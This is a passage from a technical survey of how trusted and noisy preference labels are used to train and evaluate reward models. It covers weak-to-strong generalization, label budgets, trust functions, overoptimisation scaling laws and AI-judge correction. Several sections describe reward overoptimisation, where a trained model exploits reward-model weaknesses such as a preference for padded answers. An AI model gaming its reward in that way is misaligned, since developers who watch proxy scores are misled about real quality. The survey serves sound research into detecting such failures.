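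Duan and colleagues try to remove such patterns with a reward model that builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors. They expect that encouraging the model to use few factors will remove accidental ones such as length. Training requires only the preference data, but sparsity can favor keeping a cue that predicts a large share of the noisy labels.

Other methods still use human labels, but more selectively. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with weights based on the reward model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to improve performance on a validation set. That set has the same role as the 250 STEM pairs, so it should use trusted labels.

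In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language model to compare recordings of a robot's behaviour. The algorithm trains on labels that fit the reward model's predictions well, reverses labels that strongly conflict with them, and asks people to judge a sample of the rest. On five simulated manipulation tasks, this reduced the number of human judgements by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better success rates. The method needs fewer judgements because people don't review cases where the two models agree, which also means they can't catch errors that both models share.

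## Trusted labels when the noisy labels come from a weaker model

The AI judge in the experiments by Driss and colleagues was far more capable than the reward models that learned from it. Other researchers study the opposite case, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that are better than them at tasks such as finding security flaws in a complicated program, and human judgements would then be the noisy labels. In their experiments, a weak model stands in for the people, and the tasks have known answers, so the researchers can measure how much the strong model outperforms its supervisor.

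### How much of the gap the strong model closes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the comparison at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on trusted labels for part of a dataset and had it label other examples.
2. They fine-tuned a strong model on those noisy labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on trusted labels, to find out how well it could do with good supervision.

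If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\frac{A_{\text{strong, noisy labels}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{strong, trusted labels}} - A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model gets 72% after training on the weak model's labels and 90% after training on trusted ones. With the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 40% of the gap. If it copied the weak model's answers exactly, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

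The trusted labels in the first step represent what the human supervisors already know, so it is fair not to count them. Trusted labels used to train, stop or tune the strong model in the second step should be counted, because they give it help that the supervisors could not provide.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 text-classification tasks, on chess puzzles and on the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The strong model beat its supervisor in almost every setting. On the text tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, the strong models recovered much less, roughly 10% in most cases and almost never more than 20%.

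### Stopping with labels that the supervisors would not have

The strong models overfitted the weak model's labels, and this began early in training when the gap between the two models was large. On the reward-modelling task, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The model had seen each example at most once, so it can't have been memorising individual labels. It was presumably learning which kinds of mistake its supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the strong model would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly. They also found that the strong model often agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some errors, though larger strong models copied fewer.

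To measure how much a better stopping point could help, Burns and colleagues used trusted test labels to pick the best checkpoint. On the text tasks, this checkpoint recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than the last checkpoint, and about 10 more than the checkpoint that did best on held-out noisy labels. Selecting checkpoints with noisy labels therefore achieved about a third of the possible gain. On reward modelling, the best checkpoint recovered around 5 points more than the last one.

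Burns and colleagues call this kind of stopping "cheating" and say it isn't a valid method. For their text-task results, they used noisy labels to decide when to stop training. Trusted labels still had some influence, because they repeatedly checked their methods against the true answers during development. But they tuned settings only on smaller models and on eight of the datasets, and kept GPT-4 and about half of the text tasks out of development. This indirect tuning therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the result on text.

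One of the reward-modelling figures does depend on trusted stopping. Burns and colleagues first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without preference labels, which raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 points. Adding trusted stopping raised it to 30–40%, which would make reward modelling look about as promising as the other tasks. A developer with no trusted labels should not expect to reach that figure.

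A developer with a few trusted labels could get some of this benefit. In the example above, 10 points of the gap correspond to 3 points of accuracy. If two checkpoints differ by that much in accuracy and disagree on 10% of examples, the earlier formula gives a 25% chance of picking the worse one with 50 trusted labels and a 9% chance with 200.

Early stopping on trusted labels helps less if the training loss discourages the strong model from imitating the weak one. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With the added term, when the gap between the models was large, stopping on trusted labels gained only about 5 points over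 stopping on noisy ones, compared with 15 under the ordinary loss.

They also tried training on trusted labels after the noisy ones, in a restricted form of continued fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the strong model on the weak model's labels, froze it, and used trusted labels to train only a linear classifier on its last internal representation. This averaged 78% on some of the text tasks, compared with 72% for the same classifier on a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the weak labels, and 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on trusted labels. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the right answers easier for a linear classifier to extract, even though many of those labels were wrong.

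### Two kinds of label at different prices

The number of trusted labels worth buying depends on their price. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) priced trusted labels at $1 each and noisy labels at $0.10, in an imaginary currency, and looked for the best combination at each budget. The noisy labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters. The strong model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, trained first on these labels and then on trusted labels for other examples. Each stage had its own validation set for early stopping, and the labels in those sets counted towards the budget.

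The table gives average accuracy on three question-answering tasks, where guessing would score 50%. In the last two accuracy columns, the prompt for each question included two examples with noisy labels.

| Budget | Trusted only | Best mix | Trusted only, with prompt | Best mix, with prompt | Noisy share of labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 56% or less | 70% | 59% or less | 75% | 100% |
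| $257 | 63% or less | 77% | 73% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | 88% | 88% | 0% |

The figures for trusted labels alone come from a second set of results, in which noisy labels cost $0.50. When the best purchase at that price still included noisy labels, its accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy achievable with trusted labels alone.

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. With a small budget, it is best to buy only noisy labels, because the budget doesn't cover enough labels of either kind for training to level off. With a large budget, it is best to buy only trusted labels. In between, noisy labels teach the model a good deal at first, but once there are enough of them, spending the rest on trusted labels helps more. Averaged over five tasks, this middle regime covered budgets of about $256 to $512.

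The table shows each kind's share of the labels, which differs from its share of the budget. At $257, a mix with 90% noisy labels has about 135 trusted labels and 1,200 noisy ones, and the team spends about half its budget on each kind. At $1,025, noisy labels make up 30% of the mix but take only about 4% of the budget.

The benefit of mixing trusted and noisy labels depends heavily on how well the team uses its trusted labels. At $257, the mix is at least 14 points better than trusted labels alone, but with the two-example prompt the difference is only 4 points. Even that difference is uncertain, because the 73% result has a standard deviation of 10 points across random seeds. The prompt costs almost nothing and seems to replace much of what the model would otherwise learn from over a thousand noisy labels.

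Choosing which examples to label may also help a little. Mallen and Belrose bought trusted labels for the examples on which the model was least certain after the first stage. At $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but at $1,025 it made no difference. The annotators also can't start until the first stage has finished.

These results depend less on uncounted trusted labels than most in this field, because the budget includes the validation labels. Mallen and Belrose did tune the learning rates with trusted labels, but on two other datasets. A larger concern is that luck inflates each figure for the best mix, which is the highest accuracy any mix reached at that budget. If five mixes were equally good and each varied by 2 points between seeds, the best average over three seeds would be about 1.3 points too high. That could explain much of the best mix's advantage at $1,025, but not its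 14-point advantage at $257.

The noisy labels may also be slightly more accurate than they should be. Mallen and Belrose trained the weak model on 8,000 trusted labels, then put the same 8,000 examples back into the pool that it labelled. These examples make up 14% of the full pool of 58,500, and a larger share on smaller datasets. The weak model is probably more accurate on examples it has trained on, so a dollar spent on noisy labels buys more here than it would with only new examples.

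Fewer trusted labels are enough to draw out the knowledge of a more capable strong model. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably draw out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but 256 drew out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so noisy labels could barely improve on that. Its earlier training may have made such questions unusually easy for it. Mallen and Belrose expect their results to hold best when fine-tuning draws out knowledge already in the model. They aren't sure how closely these tasks resemble ones that human experts find hard to judge.

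### Learning when to trust the weak model

Trusted labels can also help to decide which of the weak model's labels to keep. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network for this purpose. The procedure has four steps:

1. The weak model answers questions from a labelled dataset, and the trusted labels show which answers are right.
2. The small network, called a trust function, learns to predict whether an answer is right from the weak model's internal state as it produces the last token (a word or part of a word) of the answer.
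3. The weak model answers new questions without trusted labels, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The strong model trains on the answers with the highest scores.

Unlike an algorithm with a meta set, the trust function does not use the strong model's loss. Its trusted labels can also come from a different dataset than the new questions, as long as the answers have the same format. For general knowledge, the trusted labels came from MMLU and the new questions from five other multiple-choice collections. In chess, the labelled and unlabelled puzzles came from the same source.

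These are some of the results, with the size of each model in billions of parameters:

| Task | Weak model | Strong model | Before training | Random noisy labels | Trust function | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 | Qwen3, 14 | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1 | OLMo2, 13 | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 | Qwen3, 8 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
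| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma 3, 1 | Llama 3.1, 8 | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 | Qwen3, 14 | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1 | OLMo2, 13 | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Training on the same number of trusted labels was significantly better than training on filtered noisy labels in seven of the 21 main comparisons, significantly worse in five, and not significantly different in nine. The Llama result is the best evidence that filtering matters, because random noisy labels made the model worse in that case.

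Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the strong model's accuracy before training, whereas Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak model's accuracy. The first measure is stricter on general knowledge, where the largest Qwen3 model scores 79.4% without training, which would already count as 78% of the gap by the second. The first is more generous in chess, where the untrained models score zero. The reported recovery for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model is 76%, but it would be 50% if measured from the weak model's accuracy of 28.5%.

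When filtered noisy labels beat trusted ones, most of the gain comes from which puzzles the model trains on. The trust function tends to keep easier puzzles, and about 95% of the answers it kept in chess were right. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the other 5% with the official solutions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 43.6%, still above the 39.9% it reached with trusted labels on other puzzles. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, since random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%. On the trust function's puzzles, training on the official solutions worked slightly worse than training on the weak model's own moves, apparently because some of the moves marked wrong were as good or better.

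### What a trust function costs in trusted labels

A trust function needs many more trusted labels than the few hundred most earlier methods used. In a test on chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured the chance that the function scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. That chance was 76% with 100 labelled puzzles, 84% with 1,000, 89% with 10,000 and 96% with 50,000. For general knowledge, they used MMLU, with about 100,000 labelled questions. A trust function trained on chess reached 56% on the same measure when tested on multiple-choice questions, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

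On general knowledge, a method that takes much less compute did nearly as well as the trust function. It puts five worked examples in the weak model's prompt and keeps the model's most confident answers. The trust function led by at most 0.6 points for the five Qwen3 students and was slightly behind for one of them. It led by up to 3 points for the OLMo2 students.

None of the comparisons trains the strong model directly on the labelled set used to train the trust function. For general knowledge, this leaves open whether fine-tuning on MMLU and then testing on the other collections would work as well. The omission matters more in chess, where the labelled puzzles come from the same source as the test puzzles. The model trained on trusted labels used 50,000 of them. If the trust function used about as many, as it did in the tests of its design, the labels would have been much more useful as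 training data for OLMo2, but more useful in the trust function for the largest Qwen3 model.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used trusted labels for the new questions to decide how many answers to keep. On general knowledge, they kept as many as the weak model had got right, up to 2,000. In mathematics, they used a similar count, reduced to allow for the trust function's mistakes. This gives every method the same amount of training data, but it also gives the ranking methods a roughly correct cutoff, while random selection benefits only from the size of its training set. This probably inflates the ranking methods' results only slightly, because the count depends only on the weak model's accuracy, which a team could estimate well enough from a couple of hundred trusted labels.

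The chess experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 puzzles, so this problem doesn't arise there. Each model's score is its best accuracy across three ways of generating moves, which raises all the scores a little but shouldn't favour one method much.

For teams that don't know how many answers to keep, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing the lowest score to accept with a calibration set of trusted labels for the new questions. If $n$ of the calibration answers score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them is wrong, then for a threshold fixed in advance, the true share is at most

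$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. They take the lowest threshold that keeps this bound under 10%, with $\delta = 0.1$. With 3,000 calibration puzzles, the rule kept 16% of the pool, and fewer than 10% of the answers it kept were wrong.

A small trusted set can't support this rule. Even if none of the selected calibration answers is wrong, the bound falls below 10% only when there are at least 116 of them. A trust function that keeps 16% of answers would need about 725 calibration labels to select that many. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because the team tries many thresholds on the same labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues corrected for this, the lowest bound they got was about 15%, so no threshold met the target even with 3,000 labels.

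## Trusted preference labels kept for evaluating reward models

A developer who trains on every careful judgement may get a better reward model, but can't tell whether it is good enough to use. Careful judgements kept out of training show how often the reward model picks the better answer. Held-out noisy labels can't show this reliably, because a reward model that has learned an AI judge's bias towards padded answers will agree closely with that judge's labels. When the developer later trains a second model on the reward model's scores, new careful judgements show whether the second model's answers are improving or only scoring higher.

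### When the score rises and the quality falls

If a model trains against a reward model for too long, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the measurement that later work builds on. Human judges would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. The experiment had three steps:

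1. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Its choices served as the trusted labels, with a tenth of them kept for testing.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

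$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when the reward model chooses among about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The small reward model's own score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

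Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results between $n = 1{,}000$ and $n = 60{,}000$.

Random errors in the reward model can explain part of the gap between the two scores, but not the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average has a gold score only 1 point above average, on average. Answers with higher reward model scores would therefore still be better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

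*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had a loss little better than chance, and larger training sets gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$.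 A $\log M$ curve fitted almost as well, at 99.0%.

They also proved an upper limit. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can improve the average answer by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all labelled answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit bears on how many labels to spare for evaluation. With $p=1$, a developer who has 3,300 comparisons and keeps 300 out of training lowers the second term's limit by about half a percent. One who has 400 and keeps 300 lowers it by 11%.

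These percentages are rough because they apply to a ceiling, not to the score a real reward model reaches. The experiment also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts, and the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by trying many values of $n$ and checking the gold score on the test prompts. The formula therefore describes how useful $M$ training labels are to someone who already knows when to stop. A developer, who has no gold score, needs evaluation labels to find that point.

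Both experiments used a model in place of human labelers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

### How many labels a measurement takes

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 75% of pairs. With $n$ held-out pairs, the 95% interval around the measured accuracy extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{n}}$$

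either way. That is 12 points with 50 pairs, 6 with 200, 2.7 with 1,000 and 1.2 with 5,000. Two hundred careful judgements can therefore distinguish a useful reward model from one that guesses, but not a model with 75% accuracy from one with 72%.

Comparing two reward models takes more labels than measuring one, unless they are far apart. The developer should score both on the same pairs, since only their disagreements count. If they disagree on a share $q$ of pairs and differ by $\Delta$ in accuracy, the number of pairs needed to detect the difference 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

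$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

| Difference in accuracy | Disagreement on 10% of pairs | Disagreement on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |

With separate sets of pairs for the two models, a 2-point difference would take about 7,400 pairs for each.

Showing that one reward model is better than another takes far more labels than making a sensible choice between them. If two models differ by 2 points in accuracy and disagree on 20% of pairs, a developer who tests them on 200 pairs and keeps the higher scorer picks the worse model about 26% of the time. This loses half a point of accuracy on average, which may not justify collecting 3,700 more judgements. The extra judgements are needed to support a claim that a new reward model is safe enough to deploy, or better than a rival's.

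The intervals are much wider for any one kind of prompt. If a tenth of 200 pairs concern dangerous requests, the accuracy on those 20 is uncertain by about 19 points either way. Public benchmarks have the same problem. Only 160 of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, which is discussed below, test precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The top model's 66% on that part is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

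Using some of the labels in such a set for development makes its results even less precise. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops written guidance for AI judges, used 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 to improve the guidance and tested on the rest. This left 60 test cases in the part on precise instructions, which gives a confidence interval of about 12 points either way.

Errors in the evaluation labels also make reward models harder to evaluate. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested many reward models and AI judges on 16,038 votes by Arena visitors, and none agreed with more than 68.6% of them. If a random quarter of the votes are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score 75%. As with noisy validation labels, comparing two models would then take about four times as many pairs as with correct votes. A few hundred careful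 judgements may therefore be as useful as a much larger set of noisy votes.

### Why held-out pairs go stale

Each held-out pair contains two answers that a model wrote before the new round of training. Training against the reward model changes the language model's answers, so they gradually stop resembling those in the held-out pairs.

Suppose a reward model always prefers a padded answer to a better, shorter one, and is right on 78% of other pairs. If 2% of the held-out pairs compare a padded answer with a better, shorter one, its measured accuracy is 76%. A second model trained on its scores then learns to pad its answers. Once 40% of the comparisons between the second model's new answers are of this kind, the reward model is right on only 47% of them all. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs is still 76%, because neither the pairs nor the reward model has changed.

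To catch this, the developer needs fresh judgements of answers from the current model. One way is to show careful judges an answer from the latest checkpoint beside one from an earlier checkpoint, without revealing which is which. Leaving ties aside, 200 comparisons will detect a 60% preference for the earlier checkpoint about 80% of the time. Detecting a 55% preference equally reliably takes about 780 comparisons. A developer with few judgements can therefore notice a serious decline, but will probably miss its beginning. It makes sense to save most judgements for late checkpoints, where overoptimisation is more likely.

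Fresh labels can also train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. The final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, going from one round to two adds 0.69, and going from two to four adds another 0.69. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which requires each reward model to be as good as the first. Dividing a fixed number of labels among the rounds would break that assumption, so the formula doesn't show that many small rounds are best.

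Benchmarks can also go stale when developers tune reward models to do well on them. *RewardBench* (2024) gives one better and one worse answer to each prompt, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), relies mostly on previously unreleased prompts from real users and usually asks for the best of four answers. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it, partly because the format is harder and guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. But scores on the two versions matched less closely for outside models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned to the first version. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new Arena votes at any time, which would keep their pairs up to date and reduce the harm from leaked labels.

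### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Held-out accuracy is useful to a developer only if more accurate reward models produce better assistants. Frick and colleagues tested this by training a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with each of nine reward models. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model picked a preferred answer and a rejected one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the language model to favour the preferred answer. Arena visitors then compared the trained models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

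Five of the nine trained models scored above the original and four slightly below it. The best scored 1,216 on Arena's rating scale, compared with 1,178 for the original, with intervals of about 10 points either way. So training with a popular reward model that has good benchmark results could easily bring no improvement.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranks AI models, rather than single answers, had almost no correlation with the ratings, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them.

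Nine models is a small sample for such conclusions. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best predictor from a dozen measures exaggerates how well it predicts. Frick and colleagues also chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and in such a narrow range chance could turn a weak positive relation negative. Both the pairs and the final ratings came from Arena visitors, so a shared liking for a certain style would raise the correlation. It fell slightly when Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style.

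They found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the final rating better than its average accuracy did, with correlations up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area of the reward model during training. If that is right, a developer needs enough evaluation labels in each important category to find the weak ones, and 200 pairs spread over seven categories leave fewer than 30 for each.

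Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their performance in two uses. For best-of-$n$, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. For reinforcement learning, the researchers used 17 reward models with PPO, a standard algorithm. Low scores were a sign of poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models.

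Some reward models with high scores did badly in PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model started from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on a different kind of prompt. Held-out accuracy can't detect this mismatch, because the mismatch depends on both models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top-scoring one, instead of downloading that model. Developers also have to evaluate the trained assistant, which requires labels beyond those used to evaluate the reward model.

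Evaluation labels cost almost nothing when a program can check the answers. Frick and colleagues built a second dataset of 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program marked right or wrong. On coding problems, many reward models began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates grew towards 32. So the decline that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model also occurs with real correctness labels, and after very little optimisation.

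### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

An AI judge can compare thousands of new answers overnight, but its errors don't cancel out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that such judges' verdicts depend on the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, yet most evaluations treat the verdicts as true or apply only rough corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine-made ones.

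Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. For comparison $i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if a careful human prefers the trained model and 0 otherwise, and let $f(X_i)$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. There are $n$ comparisons with both labels and $N$ others, $\tilde X_i$, with only the judge's. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

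The first term is the trained model's win rate on the large set according to the judge, and the second is the judge's average error on the small set. For example, the judge might prefer the trained model in 62% of 20,000 comparisons. If, on 200 other comparisons, the judge prefers it in 61% and humans prefer it in 52%, the estimate is $62 - (61-52) = 53\%$. This corrects for the judge's 9-point bias without the developer having to know what caused it.

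The 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f-Y)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

either way. More judge labels shrink only the second term. If the judge often disagrees with people, the first term can be larger than $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, which is what the human labels would give alone, and the correction then makes the estimate worse.

*PPI++* (2023) removes this risk with a factor $\lambda$ that sets how much the judge counts. For an average, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

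$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original form, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes, the best value depends closely on the correlation between the judge and the human labels. With unlimited judge labels it is $\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, and the variance falls to

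$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is that correlation. The $n$ human labels are then worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$.

A balanced case shows how much this helps. If humans and the judge each prefer the trained model half the time and agree on a share $a$ of comparisons, then $\rho = 2a-1$, and the variance of $f-Y$ is $1-a$. With 200 human labels and unlimited judge labels:

| Agreement | Best $\lambda$ | Worth in human labels, tuned | Worth in human labels, untuned |
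|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 230 | 156 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 267 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 313 | 250 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 556 | 500 |

The best combination of AI judges that Frick and colleagues tested agreed with 68.6% of the Arena votes, which is about the level in the first row. At that level, AI verdicts add the equivalent of at most 30 human ones, however many are collected, and the untuned form loses the equivalent of 44. Agreement with careful judges might be higher, since Arena visitors make mistakes too. At 90% agreement, the 95% interval narrows from ±6.9 points to ±4.2.

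The method can also estimate a reward model's accuracy, though the gain is somewhat smaller. Here $Y_i$ records whether the reward model agrees with the human, and $f(X_i)$ records whether it agrees with the judge. If the reward model is 75% accurate and its disagreements with people are unrelated to the judge's, 200 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as 220 human labels alone when the judge agrees with people 68% of the time, and 470 when it agrees 90% of the time.

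The basic method assumes that both sets of comparisons come from the same source. If the human labels are for last month's answers, they measure the judge's bias on those answers, and the correction will be wrong if the trained model has since learned to pad its answers. The judge must also be independent of the human labels, so the developer can't use the same 200 labels to improve the judge's prompt. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of change between the two sets, but labeling a random sample of current answers is simpler and safer.

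### Tracing biased labels with a small expert set

A disappointing evaluation doesn't tell the developer which training labels are to blame. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use a small set of expert preference labels to find out. They estimate how the loss on the expert pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

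$$I_i = -\nabla L(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the expert pairs, $\ell_i$ the loss on training pair $i$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the pair raises the expert loss. The reweighting algorithm for images used the plain product of the two gradients, which captures the effect of a single training step. Including the inverse of $H$ gives an estimate of the effect after training settles at a new minimum. Computing the inverse exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

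One test of the method used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, with some labels reversed to favour longer answers (6.6% of the labels) or flattering ones (4.2%). For length, the expert set consisted of 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short. A reversed pair had a higher influence score than a normal one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, while other ways of finding unusual labels reached about 60%. As few as 50 expert pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With expert pairs from another dataset, the figure for length fell to 62%.

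The method also found errors in the original data. People reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones:

| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Of the 100 flagged labels, 47 were wrong and 38 were right. Reviewers checking pairs at random would have to check about 360 to find 47 wrong labels. The 38 correct labels were perhaps flagged because the expert set contained only cases where the shorter answer was better, so a correct preference for a long answer could also look harmful. Reversing all 100 labels automatically would make those 38 wrong, so a developer does better to send the flagged pairs to a careful judge. If the data includes who labelled each pair, averaging the scores by annotator could also show who needs clearer instructions.

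Min and colleagues simulated that kind of feedback. An expert and a non-expert scored answers on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weighted the four differently. Using influence scores from 432 expert-labeled pairs to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement between the two by 15.8 points. The simulation assumed that both gave every answer the same four scores and that the non-expert could adjust to thousands of influence scores at once, so real annotators would be harder to correct.

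Once a developer uses the expert pairs to change the training labels, the pairs influence the next reward model much as a meta set would, so they can't be used to measure it fairly. A set of cases where the shorter answer wins would also be a poor sample for measurement. A developer with 200 careful judgements could use 50 to audit the training labels and keep 150 randomly chosen ones for measurement. At 75% accuracy, this widens the 95% confidence interval from ±6 points to ±7.
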